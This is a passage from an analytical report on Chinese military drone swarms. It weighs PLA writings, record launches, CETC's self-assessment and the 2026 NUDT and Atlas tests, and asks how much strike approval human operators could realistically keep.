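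A patent likewise shows that someone has worked out a technique and wants to own it, not that a unit has adopted it or that commanders would permit its use. Even Chinese officers who praised the tests were cautious about the PLA's progress. Wang Mingliang, the air force professor who praised CETC's 200-drone launcher on CCTV in 2021, called the test an important step towards a "true swarm", which implies that the PLA did not yet have one.

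### The missing papers on autonomous strikes

The case that PLA authors are cautious rests on Chen and Stewart's findings. The authors they read wanted autonomy mainly for non-lethal functions, and one feared "chaos". None of the swarm papers they read described drones making kinetic strikes on their own.

An article in the PLA's own newspaper, PLA Daily (2020), also warned of disorder. It said that deploying AI systems in many places makes the battlefield more complex, and that the systems may conflict with one another and cause accidents. An enemy would make this worse by feeding them poisoned data. The author also described a fully automated battlefield, where AI would lock on to targets ranging from missile silos to aircraft carriers as soon as war began, and human supervision might weaken greatly or disappear. The author warned that this danger needed close attention, and that rivalry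 between great powers could bring it about even if each of them saw the risk.

The obvious objection to Chen and Stewart is that the PLA would classify its work on autonomous strikes. The institutions involved could do so. Ditter quotes a 2022 article in a Chinese ordnance journal that named three PLA institutions among the main organisations in swarm research: the Academy of Military Sciences, the National Defense University and the Air Force Engineering University.

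The more likely a research programme would be to produce open papers, the more their absence counts as evidence against it. To illustrate with invented numbers, a secret programme on autonomous strikes might leave a trace in open journals three times in ten, while a similar paper might appear one time in twenty without a programme. An analyst who began at even odds and found nothing should lower the probability of a programme only slightly, from 50 per cent to about 42 per cent. The absence of papers would be more informative about a subject on which Chinese researchers normally publish freely, such as formation flying.

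The emphasis on non-lethal functions is harder to explain by secrecy alone, because censors can remove a paper on strikes but have no need to make authors argue for caution. But some of the apparent restraint could reflect academic specialisation, since an engineer may write about formation control simply because it is a well-defined problem that a journal will accept.

PLA authors have also been willing to write about autonomous attacks when they were not describing a particular swarm. The 2011 edition of the PLA's official dictionary of military terms, as translated by China Brief, defined an intelligent weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, detect and destroy targets autonomously, and gave intelligent ammunition and military robots as examples. PLA terminology has therefore allowed for weapons that finish an attack by themselves since at least 2011. But the definition is broad enough to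 include a homing missile that a pilot has aimed at a particular ship, so it is not evidence of a policy on strike approval.

An article in PLA Daily (2021) went further and predicted that autonomous uncrewed combat would become widespread on the intelligentized battlefield, with machines identifying targets, planning their actions and carrying out strikes on their own. Together with Yuan Yun's proposal to let AI authorise tactical attacks, this shows that some PLA authors accept autonomy for attacks as well as for harmless tasks. Chen and Stewart's finding still holds because it concerns only the papers on how to build swarms, which left such strikes out. The authors who predicted autonomous strikes were writing about future war in general.

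The 2021 prediction appears in a warning about false data. The author recalled that before the Normandy landings, the Allies sent twice as many reconnaissance aircraft to the Calais area as to Normandy, and bombed twice as many targets at Calais as in Normandy. The German commander Erwin Rommel misjudged where the landing would come. The author expected this kind of deception to target machines as well as people.

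Swarms would be particularly vulnerable to deception. In a consensus model, one drone that mistakes a decoy for a launcher passes the error to all the others, and the auction then sends the best-placed drones to attack the decoy. This would leave far less time to catch the error than the weeks Rommel's staff had.

Many of Chen and Stewart's sources were written before 2024, while drone use in Ukraine was still changing rapidly and AI models were much weaker. This is a more serious problem than secrecy because researchers can use newer publications to test whether the sources are out of date.

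### Newer articles on swarms

Recent articles in the Chinese press have barely changed the published position on strikes. In September 2025, PLA Daily published an article by Chai Shan on the future of air warfare, which CASI translated and described as having "the imprimatur of orthodoxy". The Washington Times (2026) called it an internal military report, although it had appeared in the PLA's public newspaper. Chai wrote that air warfare will "ultimately and inevitably" become intelligentized. A commander could accept this claim about the character of air war and still approve every target.

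In January 2026, Pei Shuai and Shi Haiming of the National Defense University predicted in Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, that "discovery means destruction" would become the norm and that methods of command would change deeply. If destruction follows discovery at once, any human approval has to come in advance. Pei and Shi were describing a worldwide trend, and their examples included a Swedish exercise and a European swarm project, so their forecast is weak evidence of what the PLA would authorise.

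The PLA Daily article of 17 March 2026 on winning by quantity bears more directly on swarms. As McCauley reports, its authors based their argument on Lanchester's square law, under which a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers:

strength = quality of each unit × (number of units)²

A force of 200 cheap drones facing 50 better ones has four times the numbers, so each of the 50 would have to be sixteen times as effective to make the fight even.

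The law assumes that every unit can attack any enemy unit and moves to a new target when the old one is destroyed. If all 200 drones dive on the same ship, their numbers are largely wasted. Winning by quantity therefore requires the drones to divide targets among themselves quickly and well, but not to approve the strikes. The law is also a rather poor fit for drones that destroy themselves on impact, since each success reduces the attacker's numbers.

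The authors kept humans for strategic judgement, planning objectives and responding to sudden developments. McCauley's summary does not include approving each target among these tasks, but the authors did not propose handing it over to the swarm either. McCauley notes that other PLA writers on intelligentized warfare question how much autonomy the PLA will allow, and that reliance on human control could make autonomous systems less effective.

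Technical journals have gone further than the newspapers. *Key Technologies for Loitering Munition Swarm Systems* (Zou, Chang and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026, reviews research on swarms of loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area and then dive into a target. The paper, by researchers from a control-technology institute in Xi'an and several universities, covers perception, task planning and decision-making, guidance and communications, with particular attention to conditions in which the munitions have little computing power and poor connections. Loitering munitions have hardly any purpose except to strike, so Chinese researchers are now discussing strike swarms openly.

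A team at Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the institutions Kania had linked to swarm research in 2017, published the design of a system called HG-STR (Heterogeneous Graph Spatio-Temporal Reasoning) in China's leading aeronautics journal in May 2026. A heterogeneous graph maps relationships between different kinds of things, which here could be drones, targets and threats. The software analyses how those relationships change across space and time. According to DroneXL (2026), the swarm keeps hunting after an enemy has jammed its radios and blinded its cameras, and it destroyed 100 per cent of its targets in simulation.

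A perfect score in simulation depends heavily on how the researchers modelled the jamming and the targets, and real decoys and weather would presumably lower it. The test conditions matter more than the score for the question of delegation. IBTimes UK's *China's Alleged 'Find And Kill Them All' AI System Sparks Fresh Concerns* describes drones that decide on incomplete information and still coordinate when jamming disrupts their links, so any human approval would have to come before the links failed.

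The article also refers to "designated" targets. In its simulation, the researchers designate targets by placing them on the map, and no commander has to take responsibility for the choice. The term therefore may not mean that someone would choose a real swarm's targets before the drones set off. A real swarm would have to match what its sensors detect to a description such as "mobile missile launcher".

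Chen and Stewart's finding is a weaker description of the current Chinese literature now that a journal has published this paper on a swarm that finds and destroys targets without reliable communications. Its publication also shows that censorship does not keep the whole subject out of view. The paper comes from a university team, so it shows what Chinese engineers are trying to make possible, but not that the PLA has adopted the system or decided who would authorise its attacks.

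Ditter finds that the PLA is developing autonomous swarm technology for an invasion or blockade of Taiwan, possibly including attacks on ships. Drones over the Taiwan Strait would probably face heavy jamming, so the PLA has reason to want swarms that work without a link, under a broad approval given before launch. But the strait is also full of merchant ships, and drones could mistake a neutral vessel for a target and sink it. That risk is a reason to keep an officer in contact with the drones until just before they attack.

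## What record swarm launches measure

Chinese companies have mostly advertised their swarms by size. CETC flew 67 small fixed-wing drones in November 2016 and 119 in June 2017, when it claimed a world record. China Daily's *China launches record-breaking drone swarm* (2017) reported the company's statement that the aircraft took off from catapults and flew in formation. Emily Feng's *Drone swarms vs conventional arms* (Financial Times, 2017) describes a more modest scene in the film, with huge rubber bands flinging drones barely bigger than model planes into the air one at a time. TWZ's *China Is Hard At Work Developing Swarms Of Small Drones* adds that smaller groups broke away from the formation to complete separate objectives.

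Kania wrote in China Brief that these tests seemed to follow American ones deliberately, with more drones. CETC therefore had a reason unrelated to the swarm's performance to fly many drones.

### Which test used 200 drones

CETC later flew 200 fixed-wing drones, but sources disagree about when. Tate's *China likely to deploy new multiple UAV launcher in near future* gives November 2017, as does the South China Morning Post's *China tests swarm of ‘suicide drones’ launched from a truck and helicopters*. TWZ's *China Conducts Test Of Massive Suicide Drone Swarm Launched From A Box* puts the flight four months after the June test, implying October. Yicai Global reported it as news on 16 May 2018.

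The May date probably comes from CETC's publicity. The company held an event about its AI plans on 14 May 2018. Ma (2018), covering the event for Global Times, wrote that China and the United States had repeatedly broken each other's record between 2015 and 2017, ending with China's record of 200 drones. The flight therefore most likely took place in November 2017, six months before CETC publicised it.

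The figure of 200 drones is easy to attribute to the wrong test. In September 2020, a CETC research institute launched drones from a truck with 48 tubes and from two helicopters, but TWZ saw no more than 11 flying together in the film. In CETC's May 2021 test, 200 was the launcher's capacity. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) describes NUDT's swarm of more than 200 drones, which CCTV showed in January 2026.

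### The underwater record

Northwestern Polytechnical University and a company in Xi'an set the newest record by running 116 autonomous underwater vehicles at the same time. The attempt took place on 29 August, according to Shaanxi Daily's *116艘水下自主航行器同时航行创下吉尼斯世界新纪录* (2026) ("116 autonomous underwater vehicles set a new Guinness World Record"). Western outlets covered it in November 2026, including Engadget, where Hively's *A Chinese Team Made A Big Splash* (2026) presented it as a sign of geopolitical swagger.

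The vehicles swam in formation in the university's outdoor pool for 34 minutes and covered a little over 500 metres, at about a quarter of a metre per second, which is slower than walking pace. Radio and satellite navigation do not work underwater, so each vehicle used cameras to keep its place among the others. Keeping formation this way is enough to make them a swarm under the UNIDIR definition.

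A Guinness adjudicator and professors from two other universities watched the attempt, so this count was better witnessed than any of CETC's. Shaanxi Daily called the attempt a breakthrough for practical use, but a pool has no tides or waves, and Olivier (2026), in *116 drones sous-marins chinois dans le grand bain, c'est un record*, left open how the vehicles would perform at sea.

| Date | Number | Craft | Organiser | Source | What the organiser showed |
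|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 119 | Small fixed-wing drones | CETC | China Daily, Feng, TWZ | Launches one at a time, formations, groups splitting off |
| Probably November 2017 | 200 | Small fixed-wing drones | CETC | Tate, South China Morning Post, Yicai Global | These reports give the company's figure and describe no footage |
| September 2020 | At most 11 together | Loitering munitions | CETC research institute | TWZ | A 48-tube truck, single launches from helicopters, attacks on mock targets |
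| May 2021 | Up to 200 (capacity) | Launcher for drones | CETC | CCTV, cited by Ditter | A test of the launcher |
| 2024 or earlier | None in flight | Truck-mounted swarm launcher | Exhibitor at Airshow China, Zhuhai | Photograph with Liang's article | A parked vehicle |
| August 2026 | 116 | Underwater vehicles | Northwestern Polytechnical University and a Xi'an company | Shaanxi Daily | Slow formation swimming in a pool |

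### Why a light show can be larger than any swarm

The PLA Air Force marked its 77th anniversary in November 2026 with far larger drone shows. Xinhua's *Chinese Air Force anniversary celebrations kick off with 2,000-drone show* (2026) describes 15 themed displays over Zhuhai on 1 November. Eight days later, 3,000 drones flew over Changchun, in the northeast, according to China Military Online's *3,000 drones light up night sky to mark 77th anniversary* (2026).

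Commercial operators have launched far more drones at once. DroneXL reported that in February 2026 the Chinese company EHang flew 22,580 drones from a single computer, and that only about 25 of the drones loaded for launch failed to take off. Three other Chinese companies reached 33,615 in May, according to Guinness World Records' *Most remote controlled multirotors/drones airborne simultaneously* (2026).

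In a typical show, designers draw each picture as a set of points in the air. Software assigns each point to a drone and plans paths that keep the drones clear of each other. The crew loads these paths before take-off, and each drone follows its own using satellite positioning and a shared clock, without needing any information about the others.

Adding a drone to a show therefore means calculating one more path on the ground. Adding one to a swarm is harder. If every drone exchanged information with every other, a swarm of *n* drones would have this many pairs to connect:

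pairs = n × (n − 1) / 2

A swarm of 200 drones contains 19,900 pairs, and a swarm of 3,000 contains almost 4.5 million. Engineers usually avoid handling every pair by having each drone deal only with its nearest neighbours. They then have to make sure that many decisions based on partial information produce a sensible plan for the group.

In a choreographed show, people make the important decisions, including the launch time and routes, before takeoff, and there are no targets to identify, choose or approve. They can therefore delegate less to 3,000 drones in a show than to a squad of four that divides up a search.

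Drone displays are now sometimes described in the same terms as military swarms. The organisers of the 33,615-drone flight claimed "distributed control" of "a single swarm", although the record was in a Guinness category for remote-controlled drones. If the claim is accurate, the drones may have handled some of their own positioning, but they made no decisions about force. An article hosted by the China Aerospace Studies Institute attributes military potential to EHang drones that land by themselves when they cannot follow their instructions, but they do so under a safety rule that an engineer wrote in advance.

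### What a count can and cannot show

A large number of drones in the air is some evidence about launching, but less than it seems. With one launcher, the number aloft depends on how fast the crew works and how long each drone can fly:

most drones aloft at once = launches per minute × flight time in minutes

A crew that launched a drone every 30 seconds from one catapult could have 120 in the air if each could fly for an hour. That is about as many as CETC flew in June 2017, but the first drone would be nearly out of power when the last took off. A truck that launched 48 drones from tubes in half a minute would be far more useful in a war, because its drones could arrive together and the truck could leave before the enemy fired back. An analyst can judge the launch rate better from uncut footage than from a record number of drones.

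Flying many drones in tight formation without collisions is good evidence that the software controls spacing well. It is weaker evidence of networking, as the light shows demonstrate. Groups that split off to do different jobs are more informative, provided nobody scripted the split. A smaller test can also be better. In December 2017, NUDT flew only about two dozen drones but gave them a simulated reconnaissance mission to complete as a group. The team's lead professor told an official PLA publication that they had prepared for nine months and sometimes made a hundred test flights a day.

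The number of drones in a launch is also a poor guide to production capacity, since a laboratory can build 200 by hand. At Airshow China, which opened in Zhuhai on 7 December 2026, the state-owned aircraft maker AVIC showed the Yunying-200 and Yunying-500, two expendable jet-powered drones that fly at about half the speed of sound. Science and Technology Daily reported that AVIC can build tens of thousands of them a year, using stamping and automated laser welding borrowed from car factories. "Numbers are themselves a capability," the head of the development team said, arguing that an interceptor missile often costs millions of dollars and a Yunying-200 far less.

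The production figure refers to capacity, and the article mentions no orders. But if AVIC can build drones at close to that rate, the PLA could attack in large numbers without delegating many decisions to software. The Yunying drones can follow planned routes using inertial and satellite guidance, so officers could assign each one a fixed target before launch. AVIC also advertises a combat system called Kongming, which it says assesses the battlefield and devises tactics. Using it could mean delegating much more, depending on whether officers have to approve those tactics.

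The number of drones in a launch does not measure how well they recognize targets. In 2018 CETC announced a much better test, a contest for autonomous swarms whose rules Ma described. The drones had to operate without human intervention or satellite positioning from take-off to landing. In one event they had to find and hit real targets among decoys, and a team lost points if its drones hit a decoy. CETC said that air force projects would give priority to the winning technology. A score from such a contest would reflect how often a swarm attacks the wrong target. The rules also show that CETC was willing to let drones choose and attack mock targets on their own, at least in a competition.

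Flying 200 drones over an empty valley does not test their resistance to jamming. After the September 2020 launches, a Chinese military insider told the South China Morning Post that the developers still had to work out how to protect the drones' communications, and that the military had found the AI "too slow to react".

Authority to strike is the hardest thing to judge from film, even when the operator appears in it. In the 2020 footage, someone directs the drones' movements on a tablet while the drones' cameras close in on mock targets. Viewers cannot tell whether that person chose the targets, approved them or only watched.

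### CETC's own assessment

In September 2026 an institute within CETC assessed Chinese swarm technology against its five criteria. Liang's summary is unusually specific about what remains unfinished:

| Capability | What CETC calls mature or achieved | What CETC calls unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Survivability | Swarms of identical drones regroup after losses, broken links and jamming | Keeping mixed swarms working across air, land and sea under heavy interference |
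| Situational awareness | Drones pool sensor data to pick out targets, see through camouflage and fix positions | Spotting small targets against cluttered backgrounds |
| Planning and decision-making | Large fixed-wing swarms change formation, plan paths and reassign tasks | Inventing tactics and adapting to an opponent |
| Execution of the mission | Rapid deployment and the whole sequence from reconnaissance to strike and damage assessment | Coordination between air, ground and sea drones, and between military services |
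| Learning | Improvement through reinforcement learning and simulated opponents | Learning by themselves during operations |

The mature column covers routing, division of tasks and much of target identification. If CETC is right, Chinese swarms can already make most of the decisions before strike approval. The unsolved column mostly lists conditions that an enemy would create or exploit. A swarm that can reassign tasks but cannot adapt to an opponent may do well on a test range but badly against an air defence crew that moves its radars.

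CETC was evaluating technology that it sells, and the summary includes no test results. CETC was also more confident about jamming than some Chinese researchers are. *Interference management for UAV swarms* (2025), a review in a Chinese aeronautics journal, found that jamming, conflicting sensor data and changes in weather and terrain combine to make swarms less robust, which limits their use where reliability is essential. The review deals largely with civilian tasks such as deliveries and mapping, in which drones don't come under fire. Zou and colleagues' review of loitering munitions described similar problems for strike swarms.

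*国产Lattice OS* (2026) ("A Home-Grown Lattice OS"), a Kandian Shibao article promoting software from the Beijing company Zhuoyi, says that most systems on the market are still remote-controlled or pre-programmed. Zhuoyi has an obvious interest in making its rivals look backward. It is aiming for an autonomous stage in which the drones search, divide up targets and track them, while a person only gives authorisation and steps in when something goes wrong. The article agrees with CETC that the number of drones does not determine how effective a swarm is.

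CETC complained that the industry's rapid growth had led to overlapping projects and too much hype. It asked for common standards and interfaces, and for frequent, realistic drills to make swarms ready for combat sooner. As an established supplier, CETC would probably benefit from common standards and fewer rival projects, but its complaint is still credible, particularly because it set the 2017 records.

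In September 2025 the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, a professional society, issued a standard for evaluating how well unmanned systems perceive, decide and act together. Published scores under such a standard would be more useful to outside analysts than another record launch.

### Whether line units have swarms

There is little evidence that line units, the brigades and squadrons that would fight a war, have swarms, as opposed to academies and test units. In May 2020 an unnamed PLA unit trained with a system that combined drones and armoured vehicles, according to state media reports cited in DefenseMirror's *Chinese PLA Tests Drone Swarm-Armored Vehicle Integration* (2020). China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned missile maker, developed the system. That October, according to Tate, the Chinese magazine Ordnance Technology said CETC's truck launcher would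 probably enter service soon.

PLA exercises in 2021 used groups of 40 to 50 quadcopters, small drones with four rotors. These groups were much smaller than CETC's record swarms, but soldiers flying 50 drones in an exercise are better evidence of fielding than engineers flying 200. Even so, Chen and Stewart concluded in April 2025 that no swarm prototype was publicly known to be fully operational in line units. Either the magazine's forecast was too optimistic or the PLA fielded the launcher without announcing it.

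A 2023 industry report, quoted by CNA (2025), estimated that Chinese military spending on drones rose by 67 per cent after the government released its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025. That estimate covers all military drones, including large reconnaissance aircraft with their own ground crews, so it does not show how much spending on swarms rose.

Later evidence has not clearly overturned Chen and Stewart's finding. The China Aerospace Studies Institute reports that combat units began helping to validate tactics for flying crewed and uncrewed aircraft together as early as 2024. This is the closest sign of fielding because combat units took part, but a fighter accompanied by a few drones is not a swarm. In 2026, CCTV showed tests by NUDT and tests of CETC's Atlas system, but these demonstrations did not establish that line units had received either system.

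The December 2026 airshow did not fill the gap either. *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show* (Zhao, 2026), a preview, focused on two large aircraft, the CH-7 and CH-9. In the exhibition hall on 5 December, China Electronics, a state-owned company separate from CETC, presented a counter-drone drill "on the scale of a thousand drones". According to a Global Times post, the defenders of a site in Guilin stopped all of several hundred mock enemy drones. The drill is useful evidence that Chinese industry expects mass drone attacks, but it does not show that a PLA unit can carry one out or that the attacking drones coordinated with each other.

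An exercise at the air force's aviation university gives a more ordinary picture of how the PLA is learning to use small drones. In September 2026, People's Daily Online described cadets defending a radar site in northeastern China with "several" of them, the first time the exercise had made such drones a full part of the defence. Early in the exercise, cadets nearly lost control of a drone in strong wind, and technicians had to come and teach them to handle the equipment. Later, jamming filled one group's screen with static until the cadets changed frequency. The drones then automatically marked the position, speed and equipment of three groups of intruders, and a commander tapped a screen to order a simulated strike. The instructors said the sequence took tens of seconds, from detection to damage assessment.

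## What one operator decided in the 2026 swarm tests

In the cadets' exercise, only a few drones were in the air, and a commander ordered a simulated strike by tapping a screen. Earlier in 2026, CCTV broadcast two swarm tests and reported that one operator could control 96 drones or even more than 200. Accounts of these broadcasts do not mention anyone approving an attack.

### The NUDT test

CCTV disclosed the larger test on 20 January 2026, according to Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) of the Center for China Analysis. It reported that a single soldier could control more than 200 NUDT drones, which divided tasks among themselves and switched between reconnaissance, diversion and strike. The drones were fixed-wing and launched from several vehicles at once. Xiang Xiaojia, a research fellow at NUDT, told CCTV that the drones formed a swarm through "interconnection and autonomous negotiation",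 NDTV reported.

CCTV said that one person "can" control the swarm, but this does not establish that one person did so for a whole flight. CCTV's footage showed several researchers watching the drones' status on a screen.

An earlier design from the same university gives an idea of what the negotiation may involve. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Mission Oriented Miniature Fixed-wing UAV Swarms*, described a swarm of 21 drones that they had flown over an area of five square kilometres. Xiang was one of the co-authors. A mission ran roughly as follows:

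1. The operator chose a general command, such as searching for targets, tracking them or flying in formation.
2. Software on the drones sorted them into groups, based on the mission and on which drones could reach each other by radio.
3. The software broke the mission into tasks, and the drones in each group shared these out, for example through an auction. If two drones' plans conflicted, they divided the tasks again.
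4. Each drone planned its own path and flew it.

In the formation flight, the 21 drones flew in three groups of seven. Grouping cut the number of pairs that might have to negotiate from 210 to 63.

When a drone's camera detected a target, the drone circled it and kept it in view. The researchers tested recognition and tracking, but not attack. Each drone also ran a supervisory program that allowed or blocked actions according to the mission. Engineers could use such a program to block every attack until an officer approves it, or to permit attacks anywhere inside a set area. The design therefore allows either strict human control or almost none. NUDT may have changed the design a good deal by 2026.

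Liu and colleagues wanted the operator to command the mission instead of flying the aircraft. DroneXL interprets the soldier's role in the 2026 test the same way and adds that nobody could take control of 200 flight paths if the automation failed. Each drone in the 2019 swarm had a separate radio link for manual control in case of an accident, but one person can fly only one drone at a time.

### The Atlas test

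On 25 March 2026, CCTV showed what it called the first full-process demonstration of CETC's Atlas system, which consists of a launch vehicle called Swarm-2, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. Three similar-looking targets stood on a test range, one of them representing an enemy command vehicle. CCTV's military channel reported that Atlas scouted the targets, identified the command vehicle and launched drones that locked on and hit it (*首次全流程展示!国产无人机蜂群作战系统震撼亮相*, "Full Process Shown for the First Time", 2026).

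Zhang Wei, an engineer at CETC's intelligent technology institute, also described how a larger group of drones had divided its work. Some sealed off an area, others searched it and circled targets, and a third group circled in reserve, ready to replace drones the enemy shot down. His commentary appears in a second CCTV text, *大规模、全自主!我国无人机蜂群战力硬核盘点* (2026) ("Large-Scale, Fully Autonomous").

The table sets both tests against the seven decisions in a swarm mission.

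| Decision | NUDT test | Atlas test |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Unclear who gave the order | Unclear; CCTV credits "the system" with opening the launcher |
| Routing | Drones | Drones |
| Division of tasks | Drones, by negotiation | Mostly software; people can set which types of drone launch first |
| Identification of targets | Unclear | Software, from three candidates |
| Choice of target | Unclear | People, before the test |
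| Strike approval | No strike reported | Unclear |
| Halting the attack | Unclear | Unclear |

The NUDT column has many gaps because press accounts of that test focus on how the drones worked together and don't mention any target they attacked. Atlas is the better case for studying strike approval because its drones hit a target.

### Whether anyone approved the "autonomous strike"

Zhang said on camera, "Our drone swarm has autonomously identified the command vehicle. Next ..." according to *China's drone swarm system shows precision strike capabilities* (2026), a release by CCTV's international video service, CCTV+.

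The second CCTV text states that the swarm's main task was to strike the command vehicle among the three targets. People had therefore already chosen what to attack, although Zhang's words alone suggest that the swarm decided to attack. The software had to work out which of the three objects matched the description and then guide a drone into it.

The word "autonomous" is weak evidence that no person approved a strike. The same Chinese text uses 自主, the word translated as "autonomous" in "autonomous strike", to describe how drones cope with turbulence and avoid hitting each other. An engineer could call a strike autonomous because no pilot steered the drone, even if an officer had pressed a button to permit it.

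Someone could have approved the strike at any of at least three points: when the organisers set the task, when the launcher opened, or after a drone locked on to the target. The order of events would help narrow this down, but CCTV's material is inconsistent. The written account from CCTV+ puts the identification before the launch, but its shot list begins with drones launching, then shows an operator at work and screens of the range, and only then has Zhang announcing the identification.

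If Atlas identified the vehicle before launch, an officer could have checked the result while the attack drones were still in their tubes, and ordering the launch would also have meant approving the strike. If drones identified it in flight, any later approval had to reach them by radio. Zhang credited the "drone swarm" with the identification, which suggests it happened in flight, and Atlas can send reconnaissance drones up first. The editors may also have rearranged the shots.

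Most likely, the organisers approved the strike when they set the task, and nobody needed to approve it again. Zhang's "next, we will" shows that the team knew the strike was coming, so they may have had a chance to stop it. Even if nobody gave a second approval, that would be weak evidence about the PLA's rules for war, because the team had put the target there to be hit and no civilians were at risk.

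CCTV promoted Atlas alongside armed, four-legged robot "wolves". According to EMSNow, the wolves can identify and target on their own but reportedly still need human confirmation before a strike. The descriptions of Atlas include no such condition. Since Chinese media are willing to mention human confirmation, its omission is slightly stronger evidence that Atlas does not require it. But the wolves are meant to work close to Chinese soldiers, who would want reassurance that the robots will not shoot them, so the difference could also reflect what the producers thought viewers would worry about.

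The test is also weak evidence that software can identify targets reliably. A swarm choosing at random among the three objects would have hit the right one a third of the time. CCTV showed only one strike, and it probably would not have broadcast a miss. The engineers could also have trained the software on pictures of the exact target.

Identification is much harder when most vehicles are not targets. In a hypothetical district with 1,000 vehicles, three of them enemy command vehicles, software that labels 99 per cent of vehicles correctly would probably find all three, but it would also mark about ten others as command vehicles. Roughly three in four of the vehicles it marked for attack would be the wrong ones. Success against three targets on an empty range therefore does not mean that the software would succeed on a busy road.

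### Ninety-six drones in 141 seconds

A Swarm-2 vehicle carries 48 drones and launches one every three seconds, so 141 seconds pass between the first launch and the last. Two vehicles launching in parallel can put 96 drones in the air in the same time.

CCTV's clip of the "full process" lasts 79 seconds, which is too short to show even one vehicle emptying its launcher in real time. An operator may have acted during the minutes the clip leaves out.

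CCTV reported that one technician can easily control 96 drones, and compared this to holding nearly a hundred kites on one string. In *China’s Atlas System*, Gramegna (2026) instead compares the operator to someone who controls the wind, setting the intent and direction while the kites work out the rest. Army Recognition's *China’s New Atlas Drone Swarm System Demonstrates How Algorithm-Driven Warfare Becomes Operational* uses the more modest word "supervise", which the arithmetic of strike approval supports.

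If an officer needs ten seconds to look at a picture, check the location and approve a strike, approving 96 strikes separately would take 16 minutes. To finish during the 141-second launch, the officer would have about 1.5 seconds for each, barely enough to press a button and not enough to judge whether the picture shows a command vehicle or a bus.

One objection is that the officer need not finish the approvals before the last drone launches, because drones can circle while they wait. The NUDT drones of 2019 could fly for about an hour. Also, many of the 96 would be scouting, jamming or waiting in reserve. If only half of them attacked, separate approvals would take eight minutes.

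An officer could approve each strike separately, but this would lose much of the advantage of a swarm. The drones would either attack at ten-second intervals or have to circle within reach of the enemy's guns until the officer had approved all 96 strikes. That would take 16 minutes, during which a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could cover 16 kilometres. A force that wants all 96 drones to arrive together has to make each approval cover more than one drone.

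| What one approval covers | Approvals needed | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| One drone's strike | 96 | 16 minutes |
| The strikes of a squad of eight drones | 12 | 2 minutes |
| All strikes on one of six radar sites | 6 | 1 minute |
| All strikes on a single command vehicle | 1 | 10 seconds |
| Every command vehicle inside an area, before launch | 1 | 10 seconds, and none in flight |

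Approval by squad, by target or in advance would each make the claim about one operator believable, but the three methods leave very different decisions to software. If the targets are six radar sites, the officer can examine each one before the launch ends. At ten seconds per target, the officer can approve 14 targets during the 141-second launch, or one for about every seven drones. Approval by squad is safe only if the officer can see which target the squad has been given. The officer can also approve attacks on every command vehicle in an area in ten seconds, but cannot examine vehicles that the drones have not yet found.

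The Atlas test had one target, so one approval was enough. An officer could have checked the picture, approved the strike and kept control over the choice of target, however many drones took part. The test therefore did not show how an officer would manage a swarm of 96 in war, when dozens of possible targets could appear at once. The problem would be worse with NUDT's 200 drones, since separate approvals would take more than half an hour.

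### Finishing the mission with no signal

Hosford (2026), in *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, wrote that CETC's engineers claim Atlas drones can complete a mission together with "zero signal" and operate without human control. He thought similar claims from China's civilian drone industry made theirs more credible.

In Chinese, Zhang described three things CETC wants to achieve. The first was interaction without communication, which he introduced with the words "the goal is" (目标是). He wanted drones to understand their companions' intentions well enough to finish a task together even without any signal. eWeek's *China Unveils Rifle-Armed Robot Dog ‘Wolf Packs’ for AI Warfare* also reports this as a goal. The second aim was navigation without satellites. The third was for large, mixed groups of air, ground and sea drones to act with no one operating them and to "have the final say themselves"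 (自己说了算).

This reading fits CETC's own assessment from that September, which still listed mixed swarms under heavy interference as unsolved. The last aim, which an engineer stated on state television, nonetheless shows that CETC does not treat human control as a permanent part of the design, at least for operating the drones. Zhang did not say whether "the final say" included strike approval.

Xiang made a narrower claim about the NUDT swarm and presented it as something the team had tested. He said that under electromagnetic interference, the drones could plan their own paths and carry out a "coverage search", spreading out until they had searched a whole area. Tom's Hardware went further, claiming in its headline that the drones cooperate even after they lose communication with the operator. Xiang's quoted words do not establish that the operator had lost contact or that the drones attacked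 anything they found. The strength of the interference is also unknown.

A jammer could cut a swarm off from its operator without cutting the drones off from each other. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the transmitters and antennas are the same, a drone 200 metres from its neighbour and 10 kilometres from the operator receives the neighbour's signal 2,500 times more strongly. The drones could therefore keep coordinating after losing contact with the only person who has authority over them.

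An operator can also lose sight of the targets but still be able to send commands. The 2019 NUDT design sent images over a fast channel and commands over a slower radio channel, of a kind that carries about 100 kilobits per second. If an enemy jammed only the fast channel, the operator could still send approvals but would have little to base them on. Sending one 50-kilobyte picture over the slow channel would take four seconds, and sending 96 would take more than six minutes.

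If the drones lose contact with each other as well, they have to rely on what they can see and on rules they all share. Two drones might have a rule that the lower-numbered one attacks the northern launcher and the other attacks the southern one. This works while both drones can see both launchers. If smoke hides the southern launcher from the higher-numbered drone, both may attack the northern one.

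What a swarm does after losing the operator could mean any of the following:

- **Returning home or circling.** The drones make no new decision about force. They still need to navigate, which is difficult if the enemy is jamming satellite signals too.
- **Continuing to an approved target.** The drones carry out a decision that a person has already made, much as a cruise missile does. The danger is that the information is old. A school bus may have parked next to the radar since the officer looked at it.
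- **Choosing a new target.** The drones find something that nobody has examined and decide that it fits their orders. A human has approved at most a description, an area and a time.

Continuing an approved attack is easy to distinguish from choosing a new target when the target cannot move, but with a vehicle, one can turn into the other. Suppose an officer approves a strike on a command vehicle, the link fails, and the drones arrive five minutes later. At 40 kilometres an hour, the vehicle could be anywhere within about 3.3 kilometres, an area of 35 square kilometres. The drones have to search for it and decide whether any similar vehicle they find is the one the officer approved, so they may attack a different one.

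Northwestern Polytechnical University's software, which kept hunting through simulated jamming, is meant for this kind of search. DroneXL takes that goal seriously because jamming has long been the cheap and reliable defence against drones.

A drone that loses contact with its operator need not be free to attack any target. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports on a Swedish drone that selected and bombed a target but relied on a map drawn by people. If such a map marks where a drone may attack, people still make part of the decision even when the radio fails. The map's value depends on what else is in the marked area, and an area that held only soldiers at launch may hold fleeing civilians an hour later.

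Accounts of both Chinese tests trace back to CCTV's edited film, and no independent observer has described what the film left out. A more informative test would cut the operator's link to the drones after approval, move the target and leave a similar vehicle in its place. Observers could then see whether the drones turned back, searched for the original or attacked the substitute.

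## Mothership aircraft and drone-launching ships
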